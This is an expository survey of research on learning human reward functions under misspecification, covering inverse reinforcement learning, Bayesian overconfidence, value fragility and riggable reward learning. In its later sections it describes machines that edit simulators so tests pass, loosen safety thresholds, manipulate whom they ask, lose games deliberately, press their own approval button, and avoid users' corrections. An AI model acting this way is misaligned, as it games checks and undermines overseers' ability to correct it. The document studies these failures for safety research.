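Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving strong log-concavity mostly unexamined and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Two rewards can have very close parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate measure distance after removing differences that never affect the ranking of policies, including differences in scale. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and opposite rewards are at distance 1.

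They prove that, by this measure, no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small errors in predicted behaviour. If β is 1 and tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, the person picks tea 50.25% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 more, the person picks tea 49.75% of the time. So an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

This does little harm to someone who is nearly indifferent between two drinks. But a person with a very low β behaves the same way, even when the choice matters to them. For example, someone choosing between two pension plans may care a great deal about the result but barely be able to tell which plan is better.

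Skalse and Abate also show that a wrong discount factor can cause large errors, however small the discrepancy. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9, and a job requires effort worth −899 now and pays 1,000 at the next step. The job is worth −899 + 900 = 1 to the person. A machine that knows the pay and infers the total of 1 from behaviour, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, will value the pay at 910 and therefore the effort at −909. If a similar job paid 905 immediately, the machine would turn it down, although it would be worth 6 to the person. With larger sums, an even smaller discrepancy would cause the same mistake. A slightly wrong model of how the world works causes errors of the same kind.

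Hong and colleagues give a guarantee for when the assumed discount factor is wrong, provided the size of rewards is limited. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it limits the divergence D to about 11. That limit is too weak to be useful, since the tea drinker's two candidate purposes had a divergence of only 0.335.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Better human models probably give better rewards in ordinary cases, but nobody can yet certify that a particular human model is good enough. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some candidate rewards in advance might help, as long as the true reward is not ruled out.

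### A person who is still learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a fixed way of choosing, but real people often find out what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person. The person acts, sees the true reward and improves, while the machine sees only the actions. The paper's example is a film service whose user tries various genres before settling on thrillers.

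The learner is modeled in two ways. A no-regret learner can behave in any way, as long as its total regret f(T) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula to reward estimates that converge to the true rewards.

If the person is a no-regret learner, the machine can learn what they like best by a simple method. In each round, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person chose last time and 0 to everything else. If it acted on this guess, it would repeat the person's choices one round late, so its total loss would be at most f(T) plus 1 for the first round. For example, if the person loses 50 in total over 2,500 evenings, the machine loses at most 51, or about 0.02 per evening. When the situation also varies, the added 1 becomes the number of possible situations.

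Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the machine can't learn the rest of the reward function from such a learner. A user who has watched only thrillers from the start has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, but also has none if both are worth 1/2. Whatever the machine guesses, it is off by at least 1/4 for some genre in one of these cases. The machine gets no new information on later evenings, so its total error grows in proportion to T.

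A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because the machine can count the choices and apply the formula in reverse. If the user watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth ln 2 (0.69) more than comedies and ln 6 (1.79) more than documentaries. The early choices reflect the user's mistaken estimates, but their influence shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the total error in the user's estimates grows like √T, the machine's total error grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

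The bound gets worse when some option is rare, because it contains a factor of one over the probability of the rarest option. If the user picks the rarest genre once in 1,000 evenings, this factor is 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a guarantee without this factor, for a different measure of error.

With a fixed β, the Boltzmann learner keeps picking documentaries 10% of the time forever, so this person's regret grows in proportion to T. Oddly, in these two models, the machine can learn the full reward function only from a person who never stops making mistakes. The person who keeps forgetting the pill fits neither model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people fit the Boltzmann learner poorly, since it has to end up with perfect estimates of the rewards.

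### Means mistaken for ends

Even a person who chooses perfectly can mislead a machine that misunderstands why they made the choice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream.

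To show how much harm this confusion can do, they describe a world with three states:

| State | True reward | What the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | stay, or try to move to the means, which works with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | stay, or move to the end |
| End | M | nothing, as it returns to the common state |

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. The best policy always tries to move on. It spends most of its time waiting in the common state and earns about 0.97 per step on average.

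Suppose the machine's reward function is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this function, moving on earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5. The machine therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible.

An error of 6 can outweigh a reward of 100 because the machine can collect the 100 only about once in 100 steps, but it can collect the mistaken reward at every step. In this example, any error above about 2 at the means is enough to outweigh the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's future value into its reward leads to the worst outcome, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

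A common method of learning rewards causes this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the machine learns as if they judged each clip only by the rewards in it. If people also consider where a clip leads, they rate a clip that reaches only the means almost as highly as one that reaches the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, plus a constant. In the example, the machine would learn rewards of about 0, 97 and 99, when the true ones are 0, −1 and 100. From longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

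The danger is greatest where people can rarely reach what they want but a machine can easily repeat a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then lengthen the time. A machine that had learned to value the short exercises could repeat them forever, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

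A better model of people would account for their looking ahead. Marklund and Van Roy proposed one in 2024, but the 2025 paper warns that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. Its last example is a machine that people want to shut down. If the machine has learned to value the steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to keep taking them and never shut down.

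## When the true purpose is not among the candidates

A machine with an accurate model of how people choose will still fail to learn what they want if the true purpose is not among its candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that carries cups. Its owner wants the cups kept close to the table and keeps pushing the arm down, but none of the robot's candidate purposes includes distance from the table. A Bayesian learner in this situation usually becomes very sure of one of the false candidates.

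### Certainty about a false candidate

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 70% of the time, and the machine has two candidate purposes. Under the first, the person is indifferent and picks tea 50% of the time. Under the second, the person strongly prefers tea and picks it 95% of the time. Both are false, and the machine initially assigns them equal probability.

Each choice of tea lowers the log odds of the first candidate by ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.642. Each choice of coffee raises them by ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.303. The average change per choice is 0.3 × 2.303 − 0.7 × 0.642, or about 0.24. After 100 choices the log odds average 24.1, so the machine typically favours the indifferent candidate by about 30 billion to 1. (About 3% of the time, the person happens to pick tea 79 times or more, and the machine favours the other false candidate instead.)

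The winner is the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the quantity that sets how fast evidence counts against a false candidate. If P gives the true probabilities and Q the candidate's, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. Here the divergence is 0.082 for the indifferent candidate and 0.324 for the other, and the difference between them is the average gain of 0.24.

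This measure penalizes confident mistakes. A candidate that predicted tea 88% of the time would be off by only 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for the indifferent candidate, but it would still rank below the indifferent one because its divergence, 0.115, would be higher.

The candidate that predicts best may also be the wrong one to act on. If the person is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, tea is worth 0.85 more than coffee to them. Suppose coffee costs 0.1 less to make. The machine has inferred that the person is indifferent, so it serves coffee and loses 0.75 every morning. It would have served tea if it had used the candidate it rejected.

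Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved the general result for independent observations. The posterior concentrates near the candidate closest to the truth if the prior gives enough probability to candidates that predict almost as well, and if the candidate set is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the condition on the prior alone is not enough.

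If a machine's actions affect what it observes, the closest candidate can change as its behaviour does. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define a resting point for this process, where the strategy is the best one given the belief and the belief best fits the data the strategy produces. The learner may never reach such a point, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) allows for actions that never converge.

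A machine's confidence is therefore no sign that it has converged to the truth. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, so odds of 30 billion to 1 only compare one candidate with another. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data generally doesn't help either.

Jewson reviews a partial repair that raises the probability of the data to a power w below 1, so that the learner updates more slowly. With w = 1/2, the odds after 100 choices are about 175,000 to 1. This makes the learner less overconfident, but after 200 choices the odds are back at 30 billion to 1 in favour of the same false candidate.

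### What one wrong state can do

A machine this sure of a candidate acts almost as if its purpose were fixed. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how bad the result can be when that purpose is nearly right. In their model, people's values are a function f that rates every state of the world, and the machine has its own function g. Training guarantees only that g resembles f in some stated way. The machine optimises g with power k, and as k grows, the probability concentrates on the states that g rates highest. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if increasing k drives the expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and the method of optimising.

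In the first version, the world has finitely many states, ratings run from 0 to 1, and f and g differ in at most a share β of the states. If people rate some states higher than others but none a perfect 1, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is just large enough for f and g to differ in one state.

For example, two trains approach a junction where the machine controls two switches. People rate three of the four settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. A machine that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1.0 will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and the test would have to catch a single error among them.

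A catastrophe requires more errors if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic g must then misjudge every perfect state as well as overrate a terrible one, because otherwise the machine might settle on a perfect state. As long as f takes at least three different values, the threshold for β rises to the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. If a tenth of the states are perfect, the machine has to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states for a catastrophe to be possible.

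In the second version, the states are points in a continuous space, f and g are continuous, and both reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test requires that f and g differ by more than α with probability below β. Cross and colleagues proved that for every f, some catastrophic g passes this test, however small α and β are. Roughly, they construct g by adding a very thin spike to f at its worst point. The theorem assumes that the test samples states from a smooth distribution, so the samples will almost never land on a thin enough spike.

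Such an error matters more when the optimisation is stronger. Suppose people rate a million states 0.9 and one state 0, and the machine agrees except that it rates the one state 1. It reaches each state with probability proportional to e^(k·g), where g is its rating of the state and k is the strength of the optimisation. At k = 100 it ends up in the bad state about 2% of the time, at k = 138 half the time, and at k = 200 99.8% of the time. Tests of a weaker version would therefore make the machine look fairly safe.

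### Wrong exchange rates

A machine's goal can also include everything people value, but in the wrong proportions. An outcome is efficient if no attribute people value can increase without another decreasing. In the third version of the model, people value several attributes, and g increases with each but may trade them off differently than people do. When the set of possible outcomes is bounded, some g of this kind drives human value down to η or below if and only if people rate some efficient outcome at η or below.

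Cross and colleagues use the example of a restaurant where the attributes are customer satisfaction s and meals served m. Suppose the possible outcomes fill the quarter circle s² + m² ≤ 1, and people value 2s + m. The best outcome is worth 2.24. A machine that maximises s + 2m instead achieves 1.79, a loss of 20%. A machine that puts almost all the weight on meals achieves about 1. In this example, a moderate error in the exchange rate between satisfaction and meals does moderate harm, and only an extreme error leads to the bad outcome.

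The theorems show that bad purposes can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked function as "not particularly natural". To estimate that likelihood, they would need a distribution over the functions that training produces.

The comparison with the best or worst possible value can also mislead. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the worst possible value is what a malicious machine would achieve, while people usually worry about machines that do harm as a side effect. They use two other reference points, the value if nobody deploys the machine and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their small grid world example, these are about 7.8 and 0, so a machine that achieves 3.9 has fallen halfway from the first to the second.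 If the restaurant was worth 1.5 before the machine arrived, the machine that maximises s + 2m is an improvement, though it falls well short of the best possible value.

### How much the designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger argument that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed objective may take an impractical amount of information. In their model, a designer gives a very capable machine an approximate reward function over outcomes, and the machine learns how the world works and maximises that reward. One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid. If its reward counts outages and passed simulation tests, it can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can rule out this failure once someone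 has thought of it, but there are too many others to list.

Let V† be the lowest acceptable value, and ε a number slightly above the value that the machine would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable machine can bring about any particular outcome. The theorem says that the reward function must carry at least

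(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what people want. The part in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the machine will be able to reach, so the reward function has to identify a safe alternative for each case.

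With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large AI developer could easily handle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

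The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns people dislike one blackout learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes with equal rewards into cells, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be as small as for a single outcome, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable. A broad cell such as "the grid keeps running" could be reachable almost every time, and the factor 1/p would then be close to 1.

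Both theorems concern a reward function that the designer fixes before the machine learns about the world. A machine that keeps asking and updating may need far less information at the start, but Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work. That possibility supports letting the machine learn its purpose as it operates, provided it can still revise its estimate of the purpose when new evidence arrives.

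### When small errors are harmless

An error does little damage if it is small everywhere. If the learned reward is off by at most δ in every situation, no policy's value is off by more than δ/(1 − γ), and the policy that is best under the learned reward loses at most twice that. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2. The railway example fails this condition because the error at the crash is 1. *STARC* (2023) introduces distances between reward functions that bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret.

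Training usually limits only the average error, and Fluri and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose the learned reward is exact except for one option, which appears in one of every 10,000 training examples and is overrated by 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, but if the overrating makes that option look best, the machine will always choose it and can lose up to 1 with each choice.

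The loss stays small if the machine keeps to options that the data cover well. Let ε now be the average squared error on the data, and suppose that neither the machine's policy nor the best one takes any option more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The average squared error under either policy is then at most Cε, so the average error is at most √(Cε), and the machine loses at most 2√(Cε). With ε = 0.0001, this limit is 0.04 if C is 4, but 2 if C is 10,000. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument of this kind to turn prediction error into a limit on regret in one-step choices.

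Some omissions from the candidate set are harmless as well. For example, people might score everything higher on sunny days, and the candidates might be unable to represent this. The weather doesn't change which option is best, but a machine that fits the scores directly may distort its estimates to account for it. Lee and colleagues proved that fitting the differences between scores given in the same situation removes this source of error. This works only if the missing part affects all options equally, which it doesn't in the case of the robot that ignores the table.

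### Adding more candidates

In a piece for Edge, Russell proposed giving machines "very broad priors" over what people might value and making them averse to risk. Such a machine should talk with people at length and study their literature and history before it takes any serious action.

More candidates would solve the tea problem. With one candidate at each whole percentage from 1 to 99, the true one would typically lead the 50% candidate by about 3,700 to 1 after 100 choices. Extra candidates also add few mistakes if people answer perfectly. The machine that follows the majority of its remaining candidates makes at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 candidates and at most 19 with a million.

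It is hard to know what to add. A finer grid of percentages doesn't help a robot that has no concept of distance from a table. Bobu and colleagues note that even complex models may leave something out, and that a machine may overfit the latest observations if it keeps adding complexity to fit new data. A broader set of candidates also contains more purposes that fit the same behaviour.

### Reserving probability for "none of these"

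Designers could also reserve some probability for the hypothesis that every candidate is wrong. Bayes' rule requires this hypothesis to make predictions, so suppose it assigns equal probability to every rate of choosing tea from 0 to 100%. The machine gives it a prior of 1% and splits the rest evenly between the two original candidates. If the person picks tea 70 times out of 100, the observed sequence is 427 times more probable under this hypothesis than under the indifferent candidate, and the hypothesis's posterior rises to about 90%.

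Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the person picks tea 55% of the time, it typically takes about 1,500 choices for "none of these" to reach a posterior of one half, because that hypothesis spreads its predictions over so many rates. The problem gets worse when behaviour is more complicated than a choice between two drinks, because the hypothesis must then spread its predictions over many more possibilities.

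Even when "none of these" wins, the designers must decide separately what the machine should do, for example stop and ask. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a wrong reward function with feedback. Its limits on regret match those of earlier work up to a constant factor, but they hold only for rewards that are linear in known features, so they don't apply when a feature is missing.

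### Checking whether any candidate fits

A simpler test is to check whether the leading candidate predicts the data well enough by itself. The chance that an indifferent person would pick tea at least 70 times out of 100 is only about 4 in 100,000. So the data that lead the machine to favor this candidate by 30 billion to 1 are also strong evidence against it, and a machine that only compares candidates will not detect this.

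Bobu and colleagues built such a check into a robot arm. The robot uses the Boltzmann model but infers both the person's purpose and β, the person's apparent rationality. If the person's actions look random under every candidate, the inferred β is low for all of them, and the robot concludes that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The robot's model had three features, including distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right purpose in ten of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when people kept the arm away from their own bodies, its confidence was low for every candidate purpose.

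The check failed when a known feature happened to correlate with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup far from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one such demonstration that they cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and when the robot used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low again. The check can also raise a false alarm. People who tried to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it immediately, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained even though the robot knew the feature.

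When someone physically corrects the arm and β is low, the robot mostly ignores the correction. This prevents it from learning something false, but the person still doesn't get what they want. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether the person is clumsy or their purpose is missing from the candidates, and a machine that treats objections as clumsiness has less reason to defer to them.

### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

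Russell's other suggestion, risk aversion, works only while the machine is uncertain. At odds of 30 billion to 1, too little uncertainty remains for it to make much difference. Planning for the worst case among the candidates doesn't help either if none of them penalizes the harm. A safeguard against a missing purpose therefore has to work even when the machine is certain.

Cross and colleagues recommend exploring quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-looking share of the available options instead of always taking the top one. In the example with a million good states and one bad one, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% lands in the bad state about once in 10,000 tries. But a machine that makes 10,000 such decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and it gives up some value each time by not choosing the best option.

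Another option is to penalise the machine for departing from a default policy. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information the reward function carries, some combination of reward function and penalty strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information. This holds provided the policies tied for best can differ in true value. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength.

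*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that penalizing a machine for diverging from a default policy can fail when the reward function sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose the default policy takes a useless action once in 10¹⁶ choices, and the reward function overrates that action by 100 million. A machine that takes it once in 10,000 choices raises its average measured reward by 10,000, while its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default is only about 0.003. Putting an upper limit on rewards prevents this.

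Designers can also stop the optimisation early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as vectors and shows how to calculate a safe stopping point from a limit on the angle between the learned reward and the true one. Stopping there can give up gains, because going further would make things worse under just one of the possible true rewards and better under most of the others. The designers also have to know the limit on the angle, which a machine can't work out if the true reward is not among its candidates.

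## When the machine can steer what it learns

A machine can settle on the wrong purpose, even if the true one is among its candidates, when its own actions shape the evidence. If it learns from people while it works, and its reward depends on what it infers from them, it may gain by steering them towards a purpose that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because the algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right password, it has a reason to tell the user what it is.

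### Choosing which parent to ask

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer determines the child's reward function, which is either R_B for becoming a banker or R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 with R_B and only 1 with R_D.

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The child's rule is to believe whichever parent answers. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the child expects the parents to answer.

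Suppose the child is sure that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the reward function, and asking the mother is worth 10, compared with 1 for asking the father. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can change the expected conclusion, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change this average.

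Now suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the choice of parent can still change the answer the child gets, because the parents would disagree half the time.

If the child knows instead that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already true. The process is then uninfluenceable, which means that its conclusion depends only on facts outside the learner's control. Formally, some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to possible worlds μ, and

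P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The history only helps the learner work out which world it is in.

No such rule exists when the parents answer independently. In the world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. The rule would have to assign both R_B and R_D to that world with certainty, which is impossible. The child is therefore not discovering anything about which career is right.

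Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian learner's posterior, averaged over the evidence that might arrive, equals its prior. The learner can expect to change its mind, but it cannot predict in which direction.

### Losing on purpose

A machine can still exploit an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the machine plays. If it plays white, its reward function is 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, it gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the machine may swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

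The process is unriggable, because each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap. But after the swap, the machine always earns its reward by losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the machine makes the swap and then loses deliberately. If it would have won half its games by playing properly, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1. Unriggability prevents the machine from changing how likely each reward function is, but doesn't ensure that each one applies in the right circumstances.

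Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusion after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. I don't find this very reassuring, because the uninfluenceable process may involve purposes that nobody holds. For the child with independent parents, the construction assigns the reward function 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both parents would answer "banker". Someone with that reward function would want to be a banker and would also give something up to do badly as a doctor.

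### Giving up reward under every candidate

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose again that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child's choices are then worth:

| | Judged by R_B | Judged by R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

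Asking the father is better by both measures. But a child who asks the mother gets R_B and scores 9, while one who asks the father gets R_D and scores 1. The child therefore asks the mother, giving up 1 point to be judged by the easier standard.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the machine might learn. They proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The best policy for a riggable process may not do it either, and without the penalty the child sacrifices nothing. But they also proved that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another without changing how the machine learns.

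The proof constructs a table like the one above from any riggable process. If two actions lead to different expected conclusions, one can choose the rewards so that the first action is worse by 1 under every candidate but leads to a conclusion under which the machine scores higher. The theorem shows that nothing in the learning process itself prevents such behaviour, though the rewards designers choose may not produce it.

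### A machine that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The machine starts with money one square above it and a stethoscope one square below. The father is one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1. If the machine asks neither parent, its learning process assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

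The mother's answer counts as the true purpose. For comparison, a second machine uses the reward function that the mother would have named if the machine had gone straight to her, whether or not it actually does. The researchers trained each machine 1,000 times, and the policies it learned to follow have these values:

| What the machine expects | What the ordinary machine does | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | True score of the comparison machine |
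|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, but on an unknown career | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the machine can already predict exactly what the mother will say, but it walks to her and back because its reward function changes only when it actually receives her answer. The detour lowers the reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so this is a sacrifice of reward with certainty.

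The second case is more worrying. The machine knows that either parent would say "doctor", and that this would leave it with the harder goal. If it doesn't ask, it keeps a probability of one half on R_B, so it values the money at half of 10, less 0.1 for the move, though by the true measure the money is worth nothing. In Russell's proposal, uncertainty about its purpose gives a machine a reason to consult people, but here the machine's official uncertainty lets it avoid consulting them. A proper Bayesian learner couldn't do this, because if it were certain that an honest answer would be "doctor", it would already conclude that R_D is right.

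In the third case, the father is closer. Asking him and collecting the right object takes three turns, so the machine's expected score is (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the machine then collects the wrong object for a true score of −0.3. Its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45, less than half its expected score, even though this process is unriggable.

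### The reward that would have been in the envelope

The comparison machine in the grid uses a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions about an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The machine can't affect this, so it has nothing to rig.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour. The machine can write its own reward and put it in the envelope.
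- Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note tells it nothing about what people would have written.

In general, the designers choose a default policy, such as staying switched off or going straight to the mother. For each possible world, they define the true purpose as the one the original process would have produced if the machine had followed that default. The machine can act differently, and what it actually observes helps it work out what the default would have led to.

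This approach requires the designers to define what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent" in terms the machine can apply to the real world, and Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open. They also warn that a process will "almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs, because the machine's behaviour affects which changes people make and therefore affects the conclusion. Designers therefore have to work out an uninfluenceable process carefully in advance, which brings back much of the difficulty that learning the purpose was supposed to avoid.

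Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add that a machine of this kind may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This could be a serious drawback. Suppose an owner discovers a flaw in their instructions only by watching the machine follow them. If the machine had been switched off, the owner would never have noticed the flaw, so the reward in the imagined envelope would still contain it.

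Everitt and colleagues compare this remedy with a simpler one, using a grid in which the machine should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Its initial reward function favors rocks over diamonds, but a user corrects the function if the machine passes by. The machine can also reach the function's settings and change them itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner gives both rocks and diamonds positive values and collects both. A machine that evaluates its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that the user would change that function, avoids the user and collects rocks.

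The simpler remedy is for the machine to plan as though its current reward function will guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But the machine also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental changes, or to prepare for corrections it can foresee.

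The paper suggests combining the two remedies. The machine would learn by an uninfluenceable process but ignore the possibility that people might replace that process. If the process caused trouble, people could replace it and the machine would not resist. This partly answers the objection that uninfluenceable learning rules out later revision. However, because the machine is indifferent to being revised, it would have no reason to help people notice that a revision is needed.

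### Treating signals as evidence

Russell argues that a machine gains nothing by corrupting a signal if it treats the signal as evidence about what people want. In the career example, this machine is like the child whose parents agree. It has a prior over θ and a model of how people's signals depend on θ, and its learning process is uninfluenceable according to that prior and model.

Everitt and colleagues support this reply with a result about machines that learn the intended reward function directly, as the machine in an assistance game does. They show that such a machine has no reason to influence people's data except to make the data more informative. The result assumes that the data affect the world only through the machine's actions and carry no information about how the world works, and that the reward doesn't depend on the data themselves.

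The reply also depends on the machine's model of the signal. Suppose the machine assigns a 50% probability to its owner liking its work. An owner who likes the work presses an approval button 90% of the time, and one who doesn't presses it 20% of the time. If the machine waits for the owner to decide, it will see a press 55% of the time and raise its probability to 82%. The other 45% of the time, it will lower its probability to 11%, so the average over both outcomes is still 50%.

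Suppose the machine presses the button itself. If it recognises the press as its own, the probability stays at 50%. But if its learning rule treats every press as the owner's, one press always raises the probability to 82%, and five raise it above 99.9%. The process is riggable because the machine can shift its expected conclusion from 50% to 82% with one press, even though it treats every signal as evidence.

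The machine has an incentive to press the button because it plans with an accurate picture of the button but learns with an inaccurate one. A machine that used the inaccurate picture for both would expect its own presses to be as informative as the owner's, so it would have no special reason to press the button. If it pressed the button anyway, it would still draw the wrong conclusion.

A machine can't learn the right model of the signal from its data alone, because it never observes the true reward to compare the signal with. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the designers must therefore specify the model. The usual choice, the Boltzmann chooser, doesn't describe a signal that the machine has tampered with. The counterfactual method avoids this problem if people set the reward in a regular way that the machine can learn to predict, and would set it the same way under the default policy.

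### When the machine does not know which signals are false

The machine could also be unsure which signals to trust, and in principle it could model this uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether that is enough. In one of its examples, a household robot finds out that its reward sensor shorts out in the shower and then shows the highest possible reading.

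If corruption can take any form, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. The proof uses the same kind of double reversal as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational people, with the sensor in place of the planner.

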